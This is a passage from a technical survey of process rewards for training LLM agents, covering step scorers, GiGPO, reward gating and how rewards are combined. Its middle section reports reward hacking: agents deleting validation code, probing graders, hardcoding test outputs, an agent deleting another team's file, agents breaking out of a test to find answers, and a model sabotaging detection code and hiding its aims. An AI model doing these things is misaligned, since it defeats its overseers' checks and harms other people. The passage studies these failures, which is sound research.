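In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train their scorer on two quantities. "Promise" is the chance of eventual success after an action, and "progress" is the change in that chance since the previous action. Suppose an agent has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the comment box but raises its chance of success, so a good scorer should count that step as progress.

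Earlier methods labeled a step by restarting from it many times and counting successes. Xi and colleagues instead labeled earlier steps partly from the scorer's own estimates for later ones, anchored to the final result. The older approach used 1.9 times as many tokens for WebShop and gave slightly worse results.

Their main test used the scorer to guide a search that keeps several partial attempts and tries several actions from each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the percentages of WebShop tasks solved were:

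| Scorer | 4 attempts, 4 actions each | 8 attempts, 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the final outcome only | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Predicts promise only | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| Predicts promise and progress | 72.5 | 76.0 |

Without search, the imitation-trained agent solved 46.0%. The two simpler scorers did worse when the search widened. Xi and colleagues suggest that more candidates gave bad actions more chances to receive a high score by mistake. A weak scorer can thus hurt results when it is only used to select actions, even if the agent's weights never change. The search also requires returning the shop to an earlier state, which is usually possible only in a simulation.

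Xi and colleagues ran a small reinforcement-learning test on the games BabyAI and TextCraft, but not on WebShop. They report steadier improvement with their scorer than with the alternatives.

### Rubrics for software repair

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a written rubric for each bug. A model lists the files and functions that probably matter and the kind of edit the bug needs. The rubric's criteria also include avoiding pointless repeated test runs and staying within a reasonable number of steps. Another model learns to score attempts against the rubric by training on pairs of attempts. In each pair, one attempt was better because it passed the tests or because a judge preferred its method.

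Han and colleagues call this a process reward model, but during reinforcement learning it scores only finished attempts, from 0 to 1. The reward combines that score with the test result:

- failed attempt: (1 − m) × score
- passing attempt: m + (1 − m) × score

The margin m lies between 0.5 and 1. At m = 0.8, a failed attempt receives at most 0.2 and a passing attempt at least 0.8, so the rubric score can't raise a failed attempt above a passing one.

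This protection works only in groups that contain a success. If every attempt fails, GRPO's normalisation magnifies the differences in rubric score, and the agent learns entirely from the rubric. Because the score covers the whole attempt, useful and useless actions get the same credit.

In the SWE-MILE comparison, SWE-TRACE improved on outcome-only GRPO less than SWE-MILE's file and test milestones did. A model's score may add less when a program can check progress directly.

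### Step values without a judge

A designer can avoid both written subgoals and a trained scorer when attempts pass through the same states. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, GiGPO. It collects every visit to a given state across a group of attempts and compares what followed each action. As *ARLArena* (2026) sets out the calculation:

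step advantage = (return from this action onward − average return for all visits to the state) ÷ normalising factor

The algorithm adds this, with a chosen weight, to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose three attempts at the sneaker task reach the same results page, with γ = 0.9 and a final reward of 1 for the right pair. The first opens the right pair, selects the options and buys it. The second buys a hard-soled pair. The third clicks "next page", comes back and then buys the right pair, so it visits the results page twice:

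| Action on the results page | Return from that action | Difference from the average (0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 opens the right pair | 0.81 | +0.24 |
| Attempt 2 opens the hard-soled pair | 0 | −0.57 |
| Attempt 3 clicks "next page" | 0.66 | +0.09 |
| Attempt 3, on its return, opens the right pair | 0.81 | +0.24 |

Unlike ordinary GRPO, GiGPO gives the third attempt more credit for opening the right pair than for the detour.

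GiGPO rewards only the final purchase. Reaching a product page or a cart counts only through the results that follow, so GiGPO adds no new proxy for an agent to exploit, although any fault in the final check remains. It also does not solve the exploration problem, because all returns are zero when every attempt fails.

The estimates can be noisy because a return also depends on later actions, so a good click followed by a careless purchase looks like a bad click. To correct for this, *AdaStep* (2026) gives the step advantage more weight in states where the choice of action explains more of the variation in returns.

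The larger difficulty is that states may not recur. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a state provides no comparison if it is visited only once or if every visit has the same return. States recur often in small shops and text games but seldom in coding, because two attempts rarely have exactly the same files after a few edits. Even in ALFWorld, when Choudhury trained a scorer on comparisons between actions, he had to discard every state visited only once, which left a much smaller data set.

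For agents that answer questions by searching, *KnowGPO* (2026) followed GiGPO's approach and grouped steps whose retrieved text was nearly the same. Only 51.8% of steps had another step to compare with, and 79.4% of the groups contained a single step. Grouping steps by what the agent had learned so far raised the share of steps with a comparison to 97.8% and cut the share of single-step groups to 19.0%.

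Looser matching can group states that differ in ways that matter. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent. Two attempts may show the same product page while one has an unwanted warranty in its cart. If the rule considers only the page, GiGPO compares actions taken in different situations and may penalize a click for an earlier mistake.

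GraphGPO, the method that G-Skill builds on, makes fuller use of the overlaps. It scores each state by its distance from a known success, so even a page visited only once can receive a value if it leads to a page on a successful route. RewardFlow also derives step rewards from a graph of states. But a graph needs overlaps too, because if no state recurs, it breaks up into separate paths and failed attempts have no route to any success.

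### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model explained why the company had given up on process reward models. The researchers wrote that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since labeling by models gave unsatisfactory results and labeling by people did not scale. They added that a learned scorer would lead to reward hacking, and that retraining it would take more resources and complicate training. They accepted that such models could help rank finished answers or guide a search, but found that the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

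Defining a step is mostly straightforward for agents, because each click, search or edit is a natural unit. Judging steps has also become easier, because both AgentPRM methods get their labels from final results, and Xi and colleagues made this more efficient. Generated subgoals remain less dependable, because 40% of the successful attempts in MiRA's test missed at least one.

The objection about reward hacking still holds. Choudhury's agent also hacked its reward, and fixing this took the repeated retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. GiGPO and GraphGPO don't have this problem only because they use no learned scorer, which limits them to tasks where states recur.

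MiRA's lead over WebRL is evidence that learned milestones can be worth the computation they require for a 12-billion-parameter web agent. DeepSeek was training a far larger model, mostly on problems whose final answers a program could check. None of these agent experiments tested a learned scorer on a model that large.

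## How intermediate rewards are mis-specified and gamed

An agent rewarded for reaching checkout may arrive there with the wrong sneakers, because its reward doesn't depend on the product. Another agent may find a link that opens the checkout page with an empty cart, or may edit the program that detects the page. People call all three behaviors reward hacking, although the first agent did what the designer rewarded, without exploiting anything or needing any ingenuity.

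*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It draws a similar distinction between systems that technically satisfied a training signal without solving the task and systems that broke constraints their developers had believed were secure. A designer can prevent the first kind of failure by choosing a better reward, but the second also calls for better protection of the measurement system.

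### Events that leave out part of the goal

A checkout reward doesn't depend on which product is in the cart or whether the shopper consented, and a complexity reward doesn't depend on what the program does. An agent can fail in these ways just by following its reward, without any inventiveness, as it does when it deletes branches, splits code pointlessly or, in Shop-R1, overuses "terminate".

A reward can sometimes leave out part of the goal without harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher can never leave the owner worse off, because the kitchen can at most make up for one missed room. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two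 rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything the reward leaves out, taken together, matters no more than the least important thing it covers. A reward for reaching checkout fails this test because it leaves out whether the product is right, which matters far more to the shopper than reaching the page.

When a language model writes the reward function, it can reward the wrong action by mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for small grid puzzles and sometimes confused the numbers that stand for actions. A reward meant for picking up a key could then go to another action, so even an agent that learned the reward perfectly would do the wrong thing. Code checks found no such errors once the prompt fully described the puzzle's interface.

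### A bonus that outweighs the purchase

Suppose two policies shop for the sneakers. The careful one gives up when it can't confirm the details, so it reaches checkout in 60% of episodes and buys the right pair in 50%. The hasty one always takes the likeliest pair to checkout and buys correctly in 30%. A correct purchase earns 1, and the first arrival at checkout earns a bonus b. Their average rewards are:

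careful = 0.5 + 0.6b

hasty = 0.3 + b

Haste wins when 0.4b is greater than 0.2, so when b exceeds 0.5:

| Bonus | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

A bonus of 0.75 trains the agent to shop worse, even though the agent collects it only once per episode and exploits no loophole. The shopper may also lose more than the table shows, because the outcome reward is 0 for both a wrong purchase and no purchase. The hasty policy can buy the wrong pair in up to 70% of episodes, compared with at most 10% for the careful policy.

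The threshold of 0.5 is specific to these two policies. In general, the threshold equals the drop in the rate of correct purchases divided by the rise in the rate of reaching checkout, here 0.2 ÷ 0.4. A slightly hasty policy that reaches checkout every time and buys correctly in 45% of episodes would earn more reward than the careful one at any bonus above 0.125. Small bonuses therefore prevent large losses of accuracy more reliably than they prevent small losses.

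Bonuses also add up. If the careful policy gives up at the results page in its other 40% of episodes, bonuses of 0.2 each for reaching the product page, the cart and checkout have the same effect as a single bonus of 0.6, which is enough for a hasty policy to receive more reward than the careful one.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues give a definition that fits this example. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which:

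J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose J₁ includes a checkout bonus of 0.75 and J₂ counts only correct purchases. The careful policy scores lower than the hasty one on J₁ (0.95 against 1.05) but higher on J₂ (0.5 against 0.3), so J₁ and J₂ are a hackable pair. A reward for reducing complexity and the goal of simpler, working code are hackable too, because deleting a needed branch raises the reward but breaks the code.

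Whether a pair of rewards counts as hackable depends on which policies are available. With a bonus of 0.5 or less, there is no conflict if the careful and hasty policies are the only ones available. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order, as happens with potential-based shaping, and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return.

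Even a small bonus for reaching checkout can reward an agent for making fewer correct purchases. Suppose the bonus is b = 0.01 and a correct purchase is worth 1. If a change in behaviour raises the checkout rate by 20 percentage points and lowers the rate of correct purchases by 0.1 percentage points, the agent gains 0.002 from the bonus and loses 0.001 from purchases, so its total reward rises. An agent with enough freedom can find a change like this however small the bonus is.

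The harm from such trades can still be small, and it is limited when the bonus is paid only once. Suppose the best possible shopper buys correctly in 90% of episodes. It must reach checkout in at least 90% of episodes, so no other policy can reach checkout more than 10 percentage points more often. With a bonus of 0.5, the policy with the highest total reward can have a correct-purchase rate at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points below the best shopper's. This limit applies only to the policy that maximises total reward, and training may stop at a worse one.

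Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better treated as aids to training than as full specifications of what an agent should do. They add that their strict definition of unhackability weakens this conclusion, because a proxy that is hackable in principle can still be safe under limited optimisation.

### Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly

No such limit applies if the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, as Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle did. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a newer case, a puzzle in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high total reward, but it solved the puzzle in only about 5% of attempts.

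Circling could earn the agents more than reaching the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of forward steps is worth 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, which is more than the goal's reward if that is 1. A real circuit is worth somewhat less than 2 because turning earns nothing, but the agent can start collecting reward without first finding the key. Ordinary exploration also produces forward steps, and training reinforces them, so the agent can learn to circle without being inventive.

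This agent was a small network trained from scratch with PPO, not a language model, so the case is weak evidence about how often web or coding agents would find such loops. It does show how much success depends on the details of the reward. Agents solved the same puzzle 2.3% of the time without intermediate rewards and every time with rewards written by people. With rewards that Claude Haiku wrote in one try, they solved it 58.3% of the time on average. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different reward functions, compared with 0.3 points across repeated training runs with a single function.

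The one-try rewards clearly did worse than no intermediate rewards in two of the nine grid puzzles. The success rate fell from 64.4% to 38.2% in a puzzle with lava to avoid, and from 27.2% to 19.9% in one with four rooms.

This kind of gaming is hard to detect. The paper's method raised a warning when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, then asked the language model to revise its reward function. But a useful milestone produces the same pattern early in training, when the agent often gets partway and seldom finishes. In one puzzle, switching off the warning raised average success from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three training runs. In simulated running tasks, which have no moment of success, the warning appeared every time and led the language model to remove helpful parts of the reward.

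### Proxies under pressure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, and the observation now carries the name Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways in which this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Applied to checkout and complexity rewards, they are:

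| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so a top score is partly luck | Of 50 simplified versions of a function, the one with the fewest decisions is probably not the most readable |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at values that used to be rare | Cutting complexity from 40 to 15 usually makes code clearer, but cutting it to 1 may mean hiding decisions in arithmetic |
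| Causal | Something else drives both proxy and goal, so raising one doesn't raise the other | Skilled agents both reach checkout and choose well, but hurrying an agent to checkout doesn't improve its choice |
| Adversarial | An agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends | The agent opens the checkout address with an empty cart, or marks code so that the complexity checker skips it |

The regressional variant is the mildest because choosing versions with higher scores still brings some real improvement, though less than the scores indicate. Suppose a version's score is the sum of its real improvement and an independent component, both normally distributed with the same variance. A version that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better. An obedient agent can cause this variant and the causal one without looking for a flaw in the measure. The extremal variant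 requires an agent capable enough to reach unusual values, and the adversarial variant requires one that targets the measure itself.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are rare but possible. Rewards for reducing code complexity plausibly have such gaps. Most edits change the complexity count by a point or two and readability by a similar amount, but emptying a function with 60 decisions earns 60 points and breaks the program. A long search for high scores tends to end at such edits.

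Optimizing a proxy reward can suddenly become harmful. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which true performance rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study that tested deliberately imperfect rewards in several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how training against a learned score goes wrong. It described its own models as too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, but noted that more capable systems might behave differently. Agents have since become capable enough to manipulate scores in this way.

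### Interfering with the check

Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, trained an agent at LinkedIn to fix software that no longer built. In the full system, a repair counted only if the build succeeded and a language model approved the change. To speed up training, the team used a simpler environment without the language model's approval step and spot-checked repairs by hand. After 1,000 training steps, the agent repaired 24% of the test problems in that environment, up from 17% before training. Extending training to 3,000 steps raised measured success to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code.

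The agent exploited a final reward, earning nothing until the build succeeded. But a milestone such as "target test passes" relies on the same kind of check, so an agent that can delete the check can also collect the milestone reward. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking. The boundary between tampering and other reward hacking is blurred, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the program recorded its effects.

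The LinkedIn agent also learned to rerun failed builds. Some builds fail at random, so rerunning them is often sensible, but it also gives an unreliable repair another chance to pass. Intermediate checks make this problem worse because they run more often. If a check passes by mistake 1% of the time, an agent that triggers it 50 times has about a 39% chance of at least one false pass, which is enough to collect a one-time bonus.

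*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents tried to cheat on a benchmark of 20 programming tasks with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. A language model helped review 1,300 attempts. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step towards a cheat, such as probing the grading program or reading a solution file. In 10.2% (132 attempts), the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the grader. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none earned a reward. Both rates are lower bounds, because the review could miss cheats that left no trace.

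Cheating rates differed widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26.0% of its 200 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The software around the model also seemed to matter. In a smaller sample of failed attempts, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one control program and 24% with another. Attempts at cheating used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

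All of these cheats targeted the final grader and happened during evaluation, not training. But one case shows how an intermediate reward could make matters worse. A GPT-5.5 agent was writing a C compiler and could run some of the tests as it worked. Around step 513, it stopped implementing the language and began to produce handwritten outputs that matched the visible tests. A scan of the finished work caught this and set the reward to zero. If a designer had also rewarded each newly passing visible test, the agent would have collected those rewards before the scan ran, and would have kept them unless the scan cancelled them too.

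### How often current models cheat

The models in SWE-Marathon have since given way to newer ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The rates for eight of the 20 models are:

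| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

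Gray Swan's tracker counts both tampering with a scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is more like the example of the wrong sneakers at checkout than the LinkedIn agent's deleted validation code, because the amount of free space doesn't reflect whether anyone needs the files. The tracker measures how finished models pursue tasks and doesn't test rewards for intermediate steps.

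The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found lower rates of reward hacking in an earlier set of 13 models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. The shortcuts it measures include skipping verification steps and altering functions that affect the evaluation. A designer might respond by rewarding the verification step, but an agent can then earn the reward by running a check that tests nothing.

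Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell training environments. Respondents consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better at avoiding such hacking over the previous year. One said that a coding agent might search for the solution online or look up later versions of the repository that already contained the fix. Another said that hardening a grader takes "many many iterations".

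Those examples also concern final graders. Rewarding milestones would add work, because a shop with four rewarded stages has four more checks to protect against gaming. One researcher complained that many imitation websites are too buggy to be useful. A bug that lets an agent open checkout with an empty cart might never affect a grader that checks only the final order, but it could let the agent collect a reward for reaching checkout.

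### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which presents evidence that reward hacking can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. They first told a model about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to end the program early with an exit code that the grader counted as success.

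The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its aims from its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent.

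Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time.

*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on low-stakes examples of cheating, drawn from a set of 8,993 tasks, and the model then cheated more in high-stakes tasks. Cheating can also spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. The agents cheated by exploiting visible tests that decided whether their finished work was accepted. After seeing a cheat that the system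 had accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no submissions on record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no submissions.

None of these studies rewarded intermediate steps, so how far they apply depends on the kind of failure. An agent that fakes a passing test to collect a milestone reward is cheating much as Anthropic's model cheated its final grader, and could plausibly develop the same wider misbehaviour. An agent that rushes to checkout because the bonus is too large breaks no rule and deceives no one. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the wider misbehaviour arises when a model learns to do something it has reason to think is forbidden. If so, an oversized checkout bonus would mostly make the agent shop badly, and a milestone check that the agent can tamper with would be the more serious risk.

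## Combining intermediate rewards with the final result

If the bonus for reaching checkout is too large, a hasty shopping agent can earn more reward than a careful one. Designers can change the size of the bonus, and also how process rewards enter training. They can add process rewards to the outcome reward, count them only in attempts that get far enough, or keep them out of the reward altogether. This choice can determine whether the same milestones help or ruin an agent.

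### Four ways to combine two rewards

Here, o is an attempt's outcome reward, p is its total process reward and w is the weight on p. In the table, "norm" is GRPO's group normalisation.

| Rule | Formula | Failure it addresses | Learning signal it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | o + wp | Failed attempts all earn the same | The certainty that a success outranks a failure |
| Gate | o + wp if o reaches a threshold, otherwise o | The agent collects process rewards without finishing | Process rewards below the threshold |
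| Separate normalisation | norm(o) + w × norm(p) | The reward with the wider range drowns out the other | The real size of the differences in each reward |
| Alternation | Train a helper on p, then train the agent on o with some of the helper's attempts | Errors in p steer the final policy | Direct credit for good steps in failed attempts |

Suppose w = 0.5 and an agent makes four attempts at a task. Attempt A succeeds quickly, while B fails after passing many intermediate checks. A strict gate, which opens only for a success, and the other two reward formulas give these advantages:

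| Attempt | o | p | Weighted sum | Strict gate | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.89 |
| B | 0 | 6 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.11 |
| C and D | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the weighted sum, training makes the only successful attempt less likely. Any weight below 0.25 would rank A first again, which is one reason to use small weights and clipping, as SWE-MILE does. With separate normalisation, the ranking also depends on the weight. At w = 1, B would again rank above A (+0.72 against +0.28).

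The strict gate always ranks A first, but it brings back the sparse reward that milestones were meant to fix. If A had failed too, all four attempts would score 0 and the agent would learn nothing from them. In the earlier twenty-step example, that happens in 91% of groups, the same share as with an outcome reward alone. ShopSimulator's multiplicative reward has a similar drawback.

### A gate for coding agents

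In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. The agent received a final reward of 10 if its changes passed the tests, 0 if they failed, −1 if it submitted without changing anything and −2 if it never submitted. It could also earn up to 0.4 per turn: 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 for a tool call that ran and up to 0.2 for its choice of tool.

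If these rewards are simply added, an agent that makes the maximum of 15 valid tool calls and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. An agent that submits a wrong fix after five turns earns 5 × 0.4 + 0 = 2. In training, the agent learned to repeat the same kind of text search until it ran out of turns. Its completion rate, the share of attempts in which it submitted anything, fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps, while its total reward kept rising.

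The team's remedy, gated reward accumulation (G-RA), counts the step rewards only if the agent submits a code change, whether or not the change is correct. (The printed formula would also exclude the step rewards when the change is wrong, but the paper's description and its tests of different thresholds include them.) The completion rate rose from 47.6% to 93.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 22.0% to 86.0% on kBench-50, a set of Linux kernel crashes.

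Completing an episode only means submitting, and the agent did not get better at fixing bugs. Both before and after training, it solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified (one task in 500) and none of the kernel tasks. Most of its new submissions on SWE-bench Verified were empty. At the checkpoint with 93.8% completion, the agent had changed code in only 22.4% of attempts, so about 71% of attempts ended in an empty submission, up from 28% before training. The outcome reward encouraged this, because an empty submission scores one point more than not submitting and is much easier than a repair. On the kernel tasks, however, the share of attempts with a code change rose substantially, from 12% to 42%.

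Sun and colleagues also varied the gate's threshold. When the gate never closed, the agent eventually stopped submitting. When only a solved task opened the gate, submissions and code changes increased more slowly than when any submission opened it. Because the agent solved one task in 500, it almost never opened the stricter gate and had to learn from the differences between rewards of −2, −1 and 0.

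A later comparison found no clear benefit from the gate in a stronger model. Cui and colleagues used G-RA to train the 9-billion-parameter model from their SWE-MILE work. The model solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 57.9% after training with G-RA and 58.2% after training with plain GRPO. On SWE-bench Pro, G-RA was slightly ahead (34.1% against 33.9%). This was not an exact replication, because the team had to rebuild G-RA from its description and changed its advantage calculation. Their version of GRPO also penalised badly formatted output, which covers part of what G-RA rewards. Still, the result is unsurprising, since a model that already solves half the tasks has little to learn from rewards for valid tool calls.

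### Keeping some credit in failed attempts

In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that would limit process rewards without discarding them when an attempt fails. Their agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A trained model scores each step from 0 to 1 for qualities such as relevance and correctness, and the final answer earns 1 or 0.

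Their method, ReNorm, subtracts from each signal its own average and adds the results. It assumes that both averages are about ½, which gives:

step reward = step score + final result − 1

A step that scores 0.8 earns +0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. No step in a failed attempt earns a positive reward, but a step that scores 0.1 earns −0.9, so the agent can still learn which steps were better.

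The rule made a large difference to a 3-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions was:

| Use of step scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ReNorm | 49.1 |
| Added to the outcome reward | 44.6 |
| Rescaled so that their total matches the outcome reward's range | 43.6 |
| Given at each step without normalisation | 38.4 |

Search-R1, which rewards only the final result, averaged 42.9% on the same questions, so the same kind of step score could help or hurt. The scoring model was also unreliable, judging only 61.3% of steps correctly in the team's own test.

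The assumption about averages limits where the formula can work. If an agent succeeds in 1.2% of attempts and its steps score 0.5 on average, each step earns about −0.49, so the agent can reduce its losses by giving up early. In successful attempts, the formula rewards extra steps, because each one adds its score to the total. Neither problem was obvious in these experiments, where the agent settled on about one search per question.

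### Swapping the reward

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use process rewards to find successful attempts and outcome rewards to learn from them. In each cycle, a copy of the agent trains for three steps on process rewards from a learned scorer and then attempts some tasks. The program replaces the process rewards on these attempts with their final results and stores them. The original agent then trains for three steps on outcome rewards:

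update = ⅞ × update from its own attempts + ⅛ × update from stored attempts

The algorithm picks the stored attempts with the highest outcome rewards. The copy chose the actions in those attempts, so the algorithm also corrects for the difference between the two policies.

This raised success rates in WebShop with every algorithm tested. The percentages are averages of three runs:

| Algorithm | 1.5B model | 1.5B with RSPO | 7B model | 7B with RSPO |
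|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.1 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| PPO | 57.3 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| GiGPO | 67.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 77.3 |

Results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. RSPO also uses more computation than the comparison accounts for, because the copy receives as many updates as the agent. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, though. When the copy trained on outcome rewards instead, the smaller model with GRPO reached only 64.1%, about the same as without a copy.

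The process rewards seem to have helped by leading the RSPO agent to try different things. Late in training, the GRPO agent visited repeated states 1,167 times within a fixed window, compared with 623 for the RSPO agent. The same scorer worked badly as a direct training target. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on process rewards alone, its success rate rose and then fell while the process reward kept climbing.

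RSPO makes little use of the copy's failures. When the program chose stored attempts at random, most of the early ones were failures, and the final success rate dropped to 12.8%. If the copy never succeeds either, it has no successful attempts to pass on. When used with GRPO, RSPO also doesn't change how credit is assigned within an attempt, so it mainly addresses exploration.

### Using scores to decide where to try again

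A designer can also keep process signals out of the reward, as with the complexity reports that coding agents read but were not scored on. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, use step scores to choose which unfinished attempts to give more tries.

The PATR method starts four attempts at each bug. After every 13 turns, a model scores the attempts still running. PATR then continues each of the two most promising attempts in two different ways, and stops any attempt that scores far below the median or keeps repeating an action. GRPO then compares all the resulting attempts by their final results.

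In the date-parser example, the program could branch attempt B after its correct repair. A second continuation might avoid the careless edit that broke the file. If it did, the repair would receive credit from that success as well as blame from the original failure.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with PATR solved 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.2% with ordinary GRPO. Branching at random points reached 24.8%, so about half of the gain came from branching alone. The remaining 2.4 percentage points are 12 of the 500 tasks, which could be chance. Other settings for how often and how widely to branch solved between 22.0% and 26.6%. Good scores mattered more in FrozenLake, the grid-crossing task, where a program can measure the distance to the goal. There, a 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 66.5% of the time with GRPO, 56.3% with random branching and 75.8% with PATR.

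Leaving the reward formula unchanged limits the harm from a bad scorer but does not remove it. An attempt the program stops early counts as a negative example, even if it would have succeeded, so a wrong score can still discourage good actions. Li and colleagues note that their best scorer may favour actions with longer responses. PATR also can't help when every branch fails, even if some of the steps were promising.

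### When a program can check every move

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreliable scores by choosing tasks in which a program can check each move. In Sudoku, a digit earns 1 if it matches the puzzle's only solution and 0 otherwise. In Minesweeper, the program calculates the probability of a mine under every hidden square and rewards the agent for revealing one of the safest squares or flagging a square that must contain a mine. In tic-tac-toe, the program simulates 10,000 games to find the best moves.

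These checks replace the outcome reward, and training compares each move with moves at the same turn in other attempts. A simplified model shows why this can help. If all T steps must succeed, each independently with probability p, the expected update from an outcome reward is p^(T−1) times as strong as the update from checking every step. For twenty steps at p = 0.8, it is about 1.4% as strong.

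The results for a 4-billion-parameter model, as percentages of puzzles solved, were:

| Training reward | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Final result | 48.4 | 3.9 |
| Step values estimated from 100 continuations | 34.7 | 2.3 |
| Check of each move | 56.3 | 10.4 |

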